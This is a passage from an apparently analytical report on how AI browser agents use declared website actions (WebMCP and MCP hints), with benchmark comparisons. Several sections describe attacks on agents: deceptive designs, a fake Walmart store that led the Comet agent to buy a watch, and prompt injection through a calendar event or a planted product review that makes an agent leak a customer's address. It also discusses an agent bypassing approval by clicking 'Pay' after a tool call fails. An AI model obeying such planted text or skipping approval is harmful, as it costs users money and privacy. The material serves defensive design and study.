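The same company writes a site's pages and its declarations, so the screen is not independent evidence of what the site does, although people who prefer it to declarations sometimes treat it that way. The company chooses the word "Continue", the size of the button, and whether the warranty appears in large type at the top of the cart or in small type at the bottom. A screenshot shows what the company has chosen to tell visitors. It may not even match what the user would have seen, because a site can show agents and people different pages.

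A business's interest in a legible page also has limits. A shop wants customers to find the "Buy" button, but it may be less interested in showing them how to remove the warranty, refuse the newsletter or cancel the subscription. Deceptive designs mostly affect choices of this kind.

Researchers disagree about how much worse agents are than people at resisting deceptive designs. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a test on both specially built and real websites, found that these designs steered agents to the wrong result in more than 70% of tasks. The 200 human participants were steered to the wrong result in 31.0% of tasks on the built sites and 33.4% on the real ones. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer fell for the designs more often. *SusBench* (2025), which inserted deceptive designs into websites, found hardly any difference between agents and people. Its 29 human participants avoided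 the designs 67.5% of the time, the best of five agents 68.3%, and the others between 62.4% and 66.0%.

The two studies used different designs and agents, so neither establishes how an agent would do at a particular shop. In both, people fell for about a third of the designs, so seeing the screen as well as a person does wouldn't be enough to protect an agent. Recognising a deceptive design may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues cite *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested people and agents on the same 16 designs and found that agents don't reliably avoid the deceptive designs they recognise.

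The fake Walmart store where Comet bought an Apple Watch is a more extreme case, because everything on the page was part of the fraud. *Scamlexity*, a report by the security company Guardio, describes how its researchers built the store by giving one prompt to an AI website builder. Comet found the right buttons by reading the site's HTML, but ignored plenty of clues that the page didn't belong to Walmart. Google Safe Browsing, which warns users about known dangerous sites, was switched on but didn't block the page.

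In other runs, Comet refused because it detected a possible scam, or asked the user to complete the checkout. Guardio sells protection against scams and doesn't report how many runs ended in each way. Its test therefore shows that an agent could be fooled like this in 2025, but not how often.

Comet correctly identified the "buy" button on the fake Walmart site, which did submit an order with the user's card, but it was wrong about who would receive the money. The page itself couldn't reliably show this, because the fraudsters controlled all of it. The web address could, because only Walmart can put a page on walmart.com. Guardio wants agents to use the checks that already protect people, such as warnings about lookalike domains and the reputation of a web address. The browser is the natural place for these checks, which need no help from the site. They would help against a fake Walmart,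 but much less against a real shop that adds a warranty.

### Comparing the screen with a declaration

An agent that compares a site's declaration with its screen can catch errors it would miss by reading only one, because a mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong. A match proves little, since the same company writes both and a dishonest shop can put the same false claim in each.

Suppose a restaurant's tool description gives the wrong deposit 5% of the time, because the developer forgets to update it, and its booking page gives the wrong deposit 2% of the time. An agent that reads only the description will be misled in 5 bookings out of 100. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, both sources will be wrong in only 1 booking out of 1,000, and an agent that compares them will notice a difference in nearly all the other bad cases. The benefit shrinks if the restaurant generates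 both texts from one database, because a mistake there appears in both, and it disappears if the restaurant intends to deceive everyone.

It is harder for a site to deceive only agents if they compare its descriptions of actions with its page. A shop could tell agents that a trial is free while its page shows customers a price of £5. To deceive agents that check the page, the shop would have to remove the price there too, and customers might later notice the charge and complain.

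The tool's description and the screen also provide different information. The description explains what the tool does for any customer, while the screen shows this customer's order. In Yang and colleagues' example, the description "Places the order and charges the card on file" would be accurate, but only the cart would show the warranty. In *MobileGrail*, nothing on the screen shows that tapping the "Share" button is final, but a declaration could include that information.

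If the website's declaration and the screen disagree about money or about whether the user can cancel, the agent can assume the worse of the two and ask the user. Loading and reading the page to compare them loses some of the speed that declared tools are meant to provide. The comparison is worth the delay before a payment but not before a search.

Zhu and Cai want the same checks on tool calls and screen actions because an agent can otherwise bypass its controls by acting through the screen. For example, an agent might ask the user before it calls a tool marked as consequential, but not before it presses a button. If its call to a shop's checkout tool fails, it may then press "Pay" on the page without asking the user.

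## Whether a declaration can say which actions are consequential

Assume that every site is honest and that its developers keep their declarations up to date. A user would still want to know whether the agent can pick out the actions that need approval. Chrome for Developers (2026) promises that WebMCP lets agents "know exactly how to interact with page features", but an agent can know how to operate a feature without knowing what will follow. A declaration makes a consequential action predictable only if four things are true:

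1. The format has a word for whatever makes the action consequential, such as a charge or a loss of access.
2. The effect is already fixed when the developer writes the declaration.
3. The declaration covers what happens on the server and to other people, as well as on the page.
4. The agent reads the declaration as the developer meant it.

All four hold for a tool that permanently deletes one of the user's own photos, but each fails for some ordinary action on an honest site.

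### The words that exist

MCP has the largest set of hints about what a tool does. Since March 2025 it has had four, each either true or false. In this table, the client is the application that runs the agent.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default | What a client can do if it's true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, whereas "false" means it only adds things | True | Show a warning first |
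| `idempotentHint` | Calling the tool again with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Try again after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Check the result for untrusted text |

If a developer sets no hints, the client should assume the worst on all four. The maintainers explained on the Model Context Protocol blog in 2026 that they made the hints optional so that servers would be easy to write. As a result, many servers have no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

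The other formats have different gaps:

| What an agent may need to know | MCP | WebMCP in Chrome | Schema.org actions | HTTP methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It changes nothing | `readOnlyHint` | `readOnlyHint` | Some types, such as `SearchAction` | GET |
| Repeating it is harmless | `idempotentHint` | No | No | GET, PUT and DELETE |
| It removes something | `destructiveHint` | No | `DeleteAction` | DELETE |
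| It involves outsiders | `openWorldHint` | No | Some types, such as `SendAction` | No |
| It spends money | No | `consequentialHint`, along with other serious effects | `BuyAction`, `PayAction` | No |
| If the developer leaves the word out | Assume the worst | Assume the tool changes something but is not consequential | The agent learns nothing | Impossible, because every request has a method |

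None of the four has a term for an action that the user can undo only for a limited time, such as a booking with free cancellation until the day before.

### Archiving and buying

A project-management site might offer a tool named `archive_project`, which removes a project from everyone's list until a team member restores it. The tool isn't read-only, because it changes what the whole team sees. It isn't destructive in the everyday sense, because every file survives. But in the Model Context Protocol reference for C# programmers, a tool that isn't destructive makes "only additive updates", and archiving adds nothing. The developer has to either label the tool destructive, which is a warning better suited to a deletion, or label it non-destructive, which is untrue under that definition. With either label, a project manager wouldn't learn that ten colleagues will lose sight of the project until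 somebody restores it.

The same definition causes more trouble with purchases. An order adds a record to the shop's database and a charge to the customer's card but deletes nothing. A developer who follows the definition would therefore mark `place_order` as not destructive, and a client that warns users only about destructive tools would place the order without a warning. If the developer had left the hint out, the client would have assumed the tool was destructive and warned the user. A client that asks before using any tool that isn't read-only would ask before placing the order, but it would also ask about "Save cart".

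StackOne's *mcp tool annotations* documents the company's software for connecting agents to business applications. Developers label each action with its effects, such as read, write or delete, and the software automatically works out the MCP hints from the labels. An action that creates a support ticket is a "write", so the software marks it as not destructive. It would do the same for an action that creates a payment, if the developer labelled it a "write".

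The WebMCP group looked for a better word than "consequential" at its meeting on 14 May. According to W3C, Johann Hofmann wanted a hint for whether an action is reversible, because people like to try things and undo them, and agents should be able to do the same. He gave the example of email, where a user can undo a draft but not a sent message. Victor Huang worried that developers would apply "consequential" too loosely. Whether an action is reversible also doesn't determine whether it is consequential. Nobody can unsend a thank-you note, but a mistake in one rarely matters. Taking an online shop offline is easy to reverse, but the owner would want to approve it first.

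The group agreed only to identify use cases for hints. In June, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommended the read-only and untrusted-content hints in its security advice. By 1 September, it had added `consequentialHint`, for "high-stakes or non-reversible actions". Google had chosen the word that Huang doubted. Because the definition covers either property, a developer who follows it literally would mark the thank-you note the same way as a bank transfer.

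Agents that control Chrome through its developer tools protocol, an interface made for testing and debugging, wouldn't receive the new hint. For WebMCP tools, Chromium (2026) lists three annotations in that protocol: the read-only hint, the untrusted-content hint, and `autosubmit`, for forms that submit themselves. These agents can recognise a form that submits itself, but they can't tell whether the developer considers the result serious.

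### Declaring how much to involve the user

Issue 198 in the WebMCP repository proposes that developers state how far the user should be involved instead of what the action does. A developer would set `humanInTheLoopHint` to one of four values:

| Value | What the agent should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | Go ahead | Looking something up |
| `notify` | Go ahead and tell the user | Changing a temporary display setting |
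| `review` | Show a preview or summary before finishing | Preparing a draft |
| `confirm` | Get explicit approval | Sending an email, deleting a file |

A missing hint would count as `confirm`, which is safer than Chrome's default for the consequential hint. The browser could also be stricter than the site recommends. But the developer would be deciding for the user. A student might want to approve a £20 deposit that a company's travel office would let the agent pay without asking. If the user has told the agent to ask about anything over £50, the agent needs to know the amount, and none of the four values includes it.

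Dominic Farolino suggested at the May meeting that developers could put such details in the tool's description, for instance that a calendar event involves someone important and that the user can't undo the action. Hofmann objected that the hint was not meant for the model. A browser that doesn't fully trust the model could use a hint to hide certain tools from it, but only if ordinary software can read the hint's value. He also wanted simpler agents from companies with fewer resources to be able to follow the rules. A price field would satisfy both men better than a yes-or-no hint, because software can compare the price with a limit and a model can explain it to the user.

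MCP's list of hints may grow, though mostly in another direction. By early 2026, its community had made five proposals for new annotations or related features. Four concern trust, secrets, sensitive data or unsafe output. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of these together, after finding gaps while using MCP in their own products. The fifth would add a broad set of annotations for company policy and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, one of MCP's maintainers, commented on an early draft that he couldn't see how a client would behave differently if it had them. The maintainers now suggest asking of every proposal what a client would do differently.

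### Effects that depend on the call

Suppose a hotel's `book_room` tool takes the dates, the number of guests and a rate. At the flexible rate, guests pay at the desk and can cancel until 6 p.m. the day before they arrive. At the saver rate, the hotel charges the full price immediately and gives no refunds. The developer can set only one value of `consequentialHint`, which applies to both rates.

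If 70 of 100 customers choose the flexible rate, setting the hint to true means the agent interrupts those 70 before a booking they could cancel for free. Setting it to false means the agent charges the other 30 without asking. The hotel could register two tools, `book_flexible_room` and `book_saver_room`, and give each its own hint. This works with two rates but becomes unwieldy when the hotel has a dozen and changes their terms for bank holidays.

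Even here, two tools wouldn't be enough, because whether a booking can be cancelled also depends on when it is made. A customer who books a flexible room at eight in the evening for the next day has already missed the cancellation deadline. A free-text description can include the deadline, so that a capable model can work out that it has passed, but a true-or-false hint can't. Another hidden condition is whether the customer has a card on file, since the same tool may charge one customer and show another a payment form.

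For some tools, the effect depends almost entirely on the input. StackOne's examples include an action named `run_query`, with the effect "execute". A query can look up a customer's address or, if the database and the user's permissions allow it, delete every address in the table. This makes it hard for the developer to label `run_query` accurately as either destructive or not.

### Effects on the server and on other people

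Suppose a shop offers a tool named `subscribe`, with the description "Sign up for our weekly newsletter". The tool adds an email address to a list, and the description is accurate. Every night, another program at the company sends new addresses to twelve marketing partners, as the privacy notice explains. If the user unsubscribes, the newsletter stops, but the partners keep the address.

The developer who wrote `subscribe` may not know about the nightly program. So even in an honest company, a declaration can describe the function accurately but leave out what the company does with the data. A declaration like this may settle who is to blame, as with HTTP's "safe" requests, but a user who wants to keep an address private also cares about the nightly program.

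MCP's `openWorldHint` comes closest to covering this case because it concerns contact with outsiders. But "outside" could mean outside the company or outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs. StackOne sets the hint to true for all its actions because they all call other companies' services, so an agent can't use it to tell a search from a message to a stranger.

Huang thought the hint made no sense for websites, since the web is always open. Ben VanderSloot disagreed, saying that adding goods to a shopping cart stays within one site. Hofmann suggested a narrower hint for actions that are "noticeable by other people", such as sending a calendar invitation, which the user can delete but the guests have already received. His hint would also suit messages and archived projects, but it would miss the shared email address, because nobody notices anything at the moment the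 company passes it on.

### A tool named "finalizeCart"

Even when a declaration is true and complete, the agent can misunderstand it. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a shopping site with a tool named `finalizeCart`. The name could mean that the tool shows the cart for a last look or that it completes the purchase. Huang asks who is responsible if the user only wanted to see the cart and the agent buys everything in it. The site can blame the agent for misunderstanding the name, but it could have chosen a clearer name and tested it with different agents, and perhaps in different languages.

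Huang adds that this isn't really a security concern, because nobody attacks anyone. The user still loses money, and defences against fraud wouldn't help, because the shop is genuine and the tool does what its developer intended.

Hints are most useful for this kind of problem because they have fixed definitions. If the developer sets `readOnlyHint` to true, `finalizeCart` only shows the cart. If `consequentialHint` is true, the tool probably buys the goods. If both are missing, the agent has to rely on the name and the description. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that agent developers assume a tool changes something unless its description or the read-only hint clearly states otherwise. An agent that follows this advice would ask the user before calling `finalizeCart`, which might clear up the confusion. But if the description is "Finalise and review your cart", models may differ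 on whether it clearly states that the tool changes nothing.

A question to the user helps only if it contains the right information. "Do you want to finalise your cart?" is still ambiguous, and a user who expects to review the order before paying will say yes. "Do you want to pay £74 to this shop?" would prevent the mistake, but the agent can ask it only if it already knows that the tool charges £74.

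### Several tools in one session

The four conditions treat each action separately. MCP's maintainers point out that a tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent can use, so no hint on a single tool can express it. Their example is `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack using a calendar server, a tool that runs code on the user's computer, and a malicious description in a Google Calendar event.

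A single shop could offer all three. One tool might read the customer's past orders, another might read product reviews, and a third might post a public question about a product. The first two are read-only, and few people would want to be asked to approve a question about a kettle. But an instruction planted in a review could make the agent post the customer's address as a question, even if every hint on every tool were accurate.

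The danger can also come from several sites together. If the user has an email service open in one tab and a forum in another, neither site's developers know what actions the other offers. Only the agent or the browser can see all of them.

Declarations can still help identify consequential actions if they state facts about each tool and leave the overall judgement to software that tracks the whole session. The maintainers quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested three labels, for tools that read private data, tools that return untrusted content and tools that can send data out. Once untrusted text had entered a session, the software around the model would never allow all three kinds of tool in it. WebMCP's untrusted-content hint already covers the second label, and several of the new MCP proposals try to define such labels.

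### Working out the declaration at the time of the call

If an effect depends on the circumstances, the site could update its declaration when they change. A member of the WebMCP community proposed this for cases such as a music app whose tool for removing a song from the queue is useless when the queue is empty. On 25 June, the group discussed whether a page should be able to change a tool after registering it. Farolino noted that a page can already do this by removing the tool and registering it again. According to W3C, Khushal Sagar said that Gemini in Chrome sends all the current tools to the model at every step of its planning, so the model would receive a new description before its next choice.

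The group decided to sketch a way to update only the parts of a tool that the model doesn't see, such as its code. It put off updates to descriptions and inputs until agent developers show a need for them.

The hotel could already use Farolino's method. When someone selects the saver rate on the page, the page could register `book_room` again with the description "Charges £168 now. No refunds." and set the consequential hint to true. But if the agent passes the rate as an input, the page receives it only when the agent makes the call, after the agent has decided to book.

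MCP's developers could also take inputs into account. Their new group on tool annotations will consider whether a server should work out some hints while the agent is running instead of fixing them in advance. The group's charter also covers annotations on the results of calls. A related proposal, tool resolution, would let a client send the server its intended inputs before a call and get back the hints for that call. For `run_query`, the hints would differ between a lookup and a deletion.

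The tool could also stop partway and ask the user. On 11 June, Brandon Walderman presented a proposal to replace `requestUserInteraction`, the older method for involving the user, with `requestUserInput`. W3C lists three modes. In "interactive" mode the page asks the user, in "form" mode the agent displays a form for the tool, and in "url" mode the user goes to a separate address, which keeps sensitive details away from the agent. The group agreed to specify the interactive mode first and to keep discussing the others.

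The hotel's tool has the rate by the time it stops, so it can show the exact charge and wait for the user to approve it. But the user has to be present, and the agent sees only the final result. To compare the terms of three hotels, an agent would have to start a booking at each one.

### A preview before the commitment

The site can instead divide the action into two calls. The agent first calls a preview tool, which returns the price and terms for the agent's exact inputs without booking anything. A second tool then carries out what the preview described. Shopping sites already do something similar for people when they show a "Check your order" page before the final button.

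Some existing tools partly separate preparing an action from completing it. In a booking demonstration in Cloudflare's documentation, the agent calls `start_booking` without any inputs and then `complete_booking` with the guest's name and email address. The second tool waits until the user presses "Confirm Reservation" in the browser. This step protects the user from an unwanted booking, but the agent has no separate call for looking up the terms. Shopify's checkout tools also separate preparing an order from completing it.

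For example, the hotel could use a full preview when a user asks an agent on 1 March to book a room from 12 to 14 March 2027 for no more than £200, and wants to be able to cancel.

The agent calls `preview_booking` with the dates and the saver rate, and the hotel's server returns:

```json
{
  "previewId": "pv-8841",
  "validUntil": "2027-03-01T14:10",
  "currency": "GBP",
  "total": 168,
  "chargedNow": 168,
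  "refundableUntil": null
}
```

The room is cheap enough, but the refund date is empty, so the user couldn't cancel for free. The agent asks for another preview at the flexible rate. The two offers compare as follows:

| | Saver (`pv-8841`) | Flexible (`pv-8842`) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | £168 | £188 |
| Charged now | £168 | Nothing |
| Free cancellation | Never | Until 18:00 on 11 March |

The flexible rate meets both of the user's conditions. The agent calls `commit_booking` with one input, the number `pv-8842`. If the user has asked to approve every booking, the agent first shows the terms from the preview, so the user sees the actual price and deadline before approving.

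The commit tool accepts only the preview number, so the agent can't change the dates or the rate between the preview and the booking. If the price has gone up or the ten minutes have passed, the server rejects the call and the agent has to ask for a new preview. The server can also make only one booking per number and return the existing booking if the agent sends the number again. An agent that loses its connection can then safely repeat the call, which it couldn't do with the restaurant's `book_table`. The developer could truthfully set MCP's `idempotentHint` on such a tool.

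The site enforces the order of the two calls, so the pattern works even with an agent that ignores hints. MCP's maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which are enforced. The hotel can refuse to book without a preview, though it can't force an agent to read it. By contrast, Idan Levin's proposal to let pages register "skills", which are instructions for using several tools together, would depend on the agent following them.

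A preview also helps with the earlier cases. The preview for `archive_project` could show which ten people would no longer see the project and that any of them can restore it. If `finalizeCart` required a preview number, an agent that misread the name would get an error instead of making a purchase. The maintainers describe something similar in the client, which shows the files about to be deleted when a user asks an agent to clean up old ones.

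But the company still has to decide what belongs in the preview. The hotel's booking system contains the price and the refund deadline. It may have no record that the marketing department shares email addresses, so the preview will omit this unless someone connects the booking and marketing systems. Other costs depend on companies the hotel doesn't control. If the hotel charges in euros, the customer's bank sets the exchange rate later.

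Previews also have drawbacks. The agent makes an extra call and the developer has another tool to maintain, which is worthwhile for a hotel room but not for "Save cart". To honor a preview for ten minutes, the hotel may have to hold the room, so a preview isn't quite read-only. An agent that requests previews from twenty hotels could keep twenty rooms off the market for those ten minutes. The hotel could return the price without a hold, but then the room may be gone when the agent tries to book.

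Field names matter too. If one hotel writes `refundableUntil` and another writes `free_cancel_by`, an agent's programmers can't write one rule for both, and the model has to work out that they mean the same thing. A third hotel might also use `refundableUntil`, but for the last date it refunds half the money.

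## Whether declared actions make agents more accurate

Supporters of WebMCP expect agents to make fewer mistakes with tools than with buttons and forms, and Chrome for Developers promises "higher accuracy for agentic task completion". Several groups have tested such claims by giving agents the same tasks with and without tools. The tools usually raised the success rate, by anywhere from 3 to 75 percentage points. They also made agents several times cheaper and faster.

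### Tests on websites

The most direct test of WebMCP is nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (August 2026). It compares agents that use WebMCP tools with agents that work from screenshots, the page's structure, or both. The 49 tasks are spread over eight sites, including a shop, an appointment system and an events site. Agents attempted every task three or six times with each method, for 2,352 runs in all. Agents with WebMCP tools succeeded in 97% of their runs. The success rates of the others ranged from 84%, for an agent that read only the accessibility tree, to 94%, for one that combined the DOM with screenshots.

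About a third of the screenshot agents' failures came from two questions about the appointment system: which services the studio offers, and which of them is free. These agents answered correctly once in 30 runs. The agent that read the accessibility tree was right every time, so the answers were already in the page's code and nobody needed to write a tool to supply them.

The tools did worst on the only task that involved buying goods. The agent had to put a black T-shirt in the cart, enter a London address and pay with the shop's test payment method. All 21 runs with WebMCP failed, compared with only four other WebMCP failures in the whole test. Without tools, 14 of 27 runs succeeded, including all nine by the screenshot agents that used OpenAI's and Google's models. The WebMCP agents stopped after a median of 12 to 23 seconds, depending on the method, while those two screenshot agents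 took 83 and 143 seconds. Probably the shop's tools left out a checkout step and the agents didn't complete it on the page. On the other three long transactions, two appointment bookings and a ticket registration, WebMCP succeeded in 62 of 63 runs and the other methods in 72 of 81.

nekuda doesn't say who wrote the tools. The sites contain invented data, such as a "WebMCP Community Workshop", so somebody prepared them for the test and may well have written the tools at the same time. The company also has an interest in the result. According to Ora's *nekuda.ai WebMCP audit* (2026), nekuda's own site has a tool that answers questions about its WebMCP plugin. To its credit, nekuda published the failed purchase along with everything else.

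The gain was smaller in a university study. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents in four test shops stocked with 4,421 offers from real shops, and the researchers wrote an MCP server for each test shop. The 91 tasks included finding the cheapest white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage and completing a checkout. Averaged over four models, agents with MCP tools completed 62% of the tasks, and agents that read the accessibility tree and clicked completed 57%. This 5-point difference isn't purely the effect of the tools, because the MCP servers had a search engine that matched products by meaning, while the clicking agents used each shop's ordinary search box.

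Steiner and colleagues counted a search as complete only if the agent returned exactly the right list of products. They also report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that allows partial credit. An agent that finds three of four matching offers and adds no wrong ones fails on completion but has an F1 of 0.86. Measured by F1, the tools helped most with carts and checkouts, where MCP scored 0.92 and clicking 0.77. On vague requests, such as a compact keyboard for working remotely, clicking scored slightly higher, with 0.63 against 0.59 for MCP. This may be because a search tool returns only what the agent asks for, while a customer with a vague idea often needs to look around.

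### Tests on applications

In *ASIL*, Xie and Chen (2026) found by far the largest gain. They wrote adapters for 15 applications, mostly desktop programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP, that show the agent the program's state as structured text and let it change that state with a single command. Of their 380 tasks, 300 used one application and 80 moved work between several. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with the adapters and 6.6% by clicking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.2% with the adapters and 26.6% by clicking. In one payroll spreadsheet, GPT-5.4 used all 15 of its actions trying to paste text that kept landing in the wrong form. With the adapter, it filled in the cells in one action.

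The main comparison favoured the adapters, because Xie and Chen gave those agents hints about what the scoring program would check and gave the clicking agents none. In a test on 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 using adapters completed 29 with the hints and 26 without them, so the hints account for only a small part of the 75-point gap. Task difficulty accounts for more of it. On 60 easier tasks, the clicking scores rose to 15.0% for GPT-5.4 and 53.3% for Sonnet 4.6. The result most relevant to websites comes from the three applications that run in a browser (Gitea, JupyterLab and the code editor code-server), where Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.7% by clicking and 89.8% with the adapters.

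Xie and Chen also compared their adapters with existing interfaces. LibreOffice's programming interface, UNO, gives access to all its functions, but agents that used it had task completion rates 28 to 38 percentage points lower than agents with the adapter. The adapter for the drawing program draw.io did no better than the program's existing MCP tools with GPT-5.4, and worse with Sonnet 4.6. A site can therefore have a complete interface for programs that still works badly for agents. The researchers who wrote the better LibreOffice interface knew what agents find difficult.

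The number of tools also affects accuracy. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test on desktop tasks, MCP tools raised accuracy for most models. But without the step that picks out the relevant tools for each task, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

### Studies in which the tools always worked

Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose *web verbs*, which are functions with defined inputs and outputs for common actions on websites. They wrote verbs for more than ten sites, tested agents on more than 100 complex tasks, and report that the agents completed all of them. They describe two cases but don't report how often an ordinary browser agent, which works by clicking, would have completed the same tasks.

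In one case, the user wants hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance to several museums. With declared actions, the agent wrote a short program that looked up the distance from each hotel to each museum and added them up. The browser agent made no wrong click, but it planned a single route through all the museums and used the length of that route instead. A better model might have calculated the right total from the same pages. In the other case, the user wants seven pieces of furniture with the best overall ratings for at most $1,000. The browser agent chose items one at a time until it had spent too much, then stopped with some pieces missing.

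Schultze and colleagues tested VOIX, their framework for declaring tools in HTML, at a three-day event where 16 developers in six teams built applications and wrote the tools themselves. This is the only one of these studies in which people other than the researchers are known to have written the tools. The developers had a workshop, documentation and mentors, which an ordinary developer wouldn't have. They gave VOIX an average of 72 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, slightly above the usual 68. They found the HTML easy but had trouble deciding which actions should have a tool.

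The researchers then timed 11 tasks in three of the applications. VOIX completed all 11 on the first attempt. Comet failed one, and an agent built with the research framework BrowserGym failed two, even though both were allowed three attempts. The three systems used different models, and each reported time comes from a single run.

| Study | Who wrote the tools | Success with tools | Success without tools |
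|---|---|---|---|
| nekuda | Not stated | 97% of runs | 84% to 94%, depending on the method |
| Steiner and colleagues, MCP | The researchers | 62% of tasks | 57% |
| Xie and Chen, GPT-5.4 | The researchers | 81.6% | 6.6% |
| Xie and Chen, Sonnet 4.6 | The researchers | 81.2% | 26.6% |
| Schultze and colleagues | Developers at the event | 11 of 11 tasks | 10 of 11 (Comet), 9 of 11 (BrowserGym) |
| Jiang and colleagues | The researchers | All of more than 100 tasks | Not reported |

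The right-hand columns show what agents can do with carefully written tools, usually made with the test in mind. An ordinary shop's tools may be worse, and none of these studies measured by how much.

### Cost and speed

In his August comment to the W3C's reviewers, Farolino wrote that tools were "3-8x cheaper" and "4-5x faster" than operating the page. He attributed these figures to studies by unnamed independent developers. He linked to one report, hosted on Anthropic's Claude site, and promised more. He didn't say in the comment which sites or models the developers tested, or who wrote the tools.

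Two weeks later, WindTunnel produced similar figures with a published method. Agents with WebMCP tools took a median of 7 or 8 seconds per task, against 22 to 45 seconds for agents without them. The median cost per task was 0.4 to 1.1 cents with tools and 2 to 11 cents without. The cost gap grew with task length, from 6 times for tasks of one or two steps to nearly 12 times for tasks of eight to fifteen steps. An agent that works from the page has to reread it at every step, while a tool returns a short result.

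Agents were also faster with declared actions in the other studies. Steiner and colleagues' clicking agents took an average of 291 seconds per task, while their MCP agents took 62 seconds at about half the cost. Agents using NLWeb were as accurate as those using MCP but needed about half as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). All four shops returned results in the same schema.org format with NLWeb, whereas each shop had its own format with MCP. In the VOIX test, Comet took between 3 and 80 times as long as VOIX on the tasks that both completed.

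These figures don't include the cost of writing and maintaining the tools. The site's developers do that work, while the savings go to whoever pays for the model. A shop might still gain if faster agents bring it more orders, but none of the studies tested this.

### Whether the gain shrinks as screen-based agents improve

Success rates for screen-based agents vary widely between tests. In WindTunnel, they succeeded in 86% to 91% of runs, while in Xie and Chen's test the better of the two models scored 26.6%. WindTunnel's tasks are mostly short, and it usually checks one thing at the end, such as whether the answer contains the right word. Xie and Chen's tasks have several checkpoints, and the agent must pass all the required ones. With partial credit, the screen-based scores in their test rise from 6.6% to 11.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 26.6% to 30.3% for Sonnet 4.6.

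Sonnet's 81.2% with adapters seems to follow the more generous rule, because no whole number of completed tasks out of 380 gives that percentage (308 gives 81.1% and 309 gives 81.3%). Comparing it with the 30.3% hardly changes the result, but the number of steps allowed matters more. Sonnet's clicking score fell from 26.6% to 17.9% when Xie and Chen counted only the first 15 actions instead of 50.

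Agents have probably improved on tasks that change something on a site. *Web Bench*, an earlier test on 452 live websites by Skyvern, which sells a browser agent, found that all agents did poorly at logging in, filling out forms and downloading files. In WindTunnel, agents without tools registered two people for an event in all 27 runs. But WindTunnel's prepared sites are probably easier than live ones, so the difference may not be entirely due to better agents.

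A clear answer would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks with the same tools. Steiner and colleagues come closest, since they used models of different strengths. When the user named a specific product, the clicking agent's F1 rose from 0.74 with GPT-4.1 to 0.83 with GPT-5. Tools still helped the stronger model, raising GPT-5's F1 to 0.96. On vague requests, GPT-4.1 with MCP completed only 11% of the tasks, so weaker models can do badly even with tools.

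Declared actions can add little accuracy on easy sites, because an agent that already succeeds 94% of the time by clicking can gain at most 6 points. On long tasks, the gain should last longer as models improve. An agent that got 99.5% of its steps right and never recovered from a mistake would complete 78% of tasks that take 50 clicks, and 97.5% of those that take five tool calls. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the difference would be smaller. Jiang and colleagues cite task length to answer the objection that better models will make tools unnecessary. Their argument is sound for long tasks, though their own two cases mostly involve errors of reasoning. The savings in cost and time will probably outlast the gain in accuracy, since even a perfect screen-based agent has to read each page.

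### Unwanted purchases, deletions and messages

These comparisons measured how often an agent finished a task it had clear orders to do. None counted unwanted purchases, deletions or messages, or measured whether agents asked the user at the right moments. Completion rates are a poor guide to harm, because an agent that gives up at the checkout and an agent that orders the wrong goods both fail, but only the second costs the user money. When WebMCP agents failed to buy the T-shirt, most likely nothing happened.

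An agent can also be marked successful despite an unwanted result. In one WindTunnel task, the agent has to book a consultation and then cancel it. The published check requires only that the database contain two customers, so an agent that never cancelled would apparently pass. The check for the T-shirt purchase requires only that there be one order, so it would catch an agent that ordered twice but not one that chose the wrong size or colour.

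Two of WindTunnel's tasks come close to testing restraint. In one, the agent must find out whether a private application is accessible to visitors who haven't signed in, without signing in itself. In the other, the agent must try to order five tickets at once and, if the site doesn't allow it, report the limit and stop. All 96 runs passed. But the checks cover only the agent's answer, so they wouldn't detect an agent that had signed in anyway or ordered four tickets along the way.

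These tests would probably penalise an agent for asking the user to confirm a payment. The instructions contain everything the agent needs, including permission to pay, and nobody is there to answer, so an agent that stopped before paying would count as a failure. Xie and Chen recommend confirmation before destructive actions on real accounts, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the user confirm consequential steps, but neither group tested this.

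A tool can also do more damage than a click. One of Jiang and colleagues' verbs for Google Maps, `deleteList`, deletes every saved list whose name contains the text the agent supplies. An agent asked to delete the list "Rome" would also delete "Rome with Anna". The description states this rule accurately, but an agent trying to finish quickly could easily overlook it. Tools are also faster, which makes the user less likely to step in. In the VOIX test, deleting an object took about one second with VOIX and 16 seconds with Comet.

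Two tests described earlier measured more relevant outcomes. Veer's counted how often an agent fell for deceptive designs, and INTACT's counted how often the system would have questioned the user, but neither gave its agents declarations. A suitable experiment would use one shop and the same agents, with and without `consequentialHint` on its tools, and count unapproved charges and unnecessary questions. To improve accuracy, the hint would have to reduce one kind of error without adding much to the other.

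## Why declarations turn out missing, wrong or false

Most of the tests of declared actions used tools written carefully for the purpose. On an ordinary site, an agent may find no declaration, or one that doesn't match what the site does. The developer may have neglected to write or update the declaration, or may have described the action incorrectly. The people who run the site may also have deliberately published a false declaration.

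An agent can't tell outdated, mistaken and deceptive declarations apart just by reading them. Suppose a restaurant's tool description lists a £20 deposit, but the restaurant charges £30. The owner may have raised the deposit and forgotten to update the description, typed the wrong figure, or hoped that customers would book before they noticed. The customer pays £10 more than expected in each case, but a reminder to the developer would fix only the first two.

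### Hints that nobody fills in

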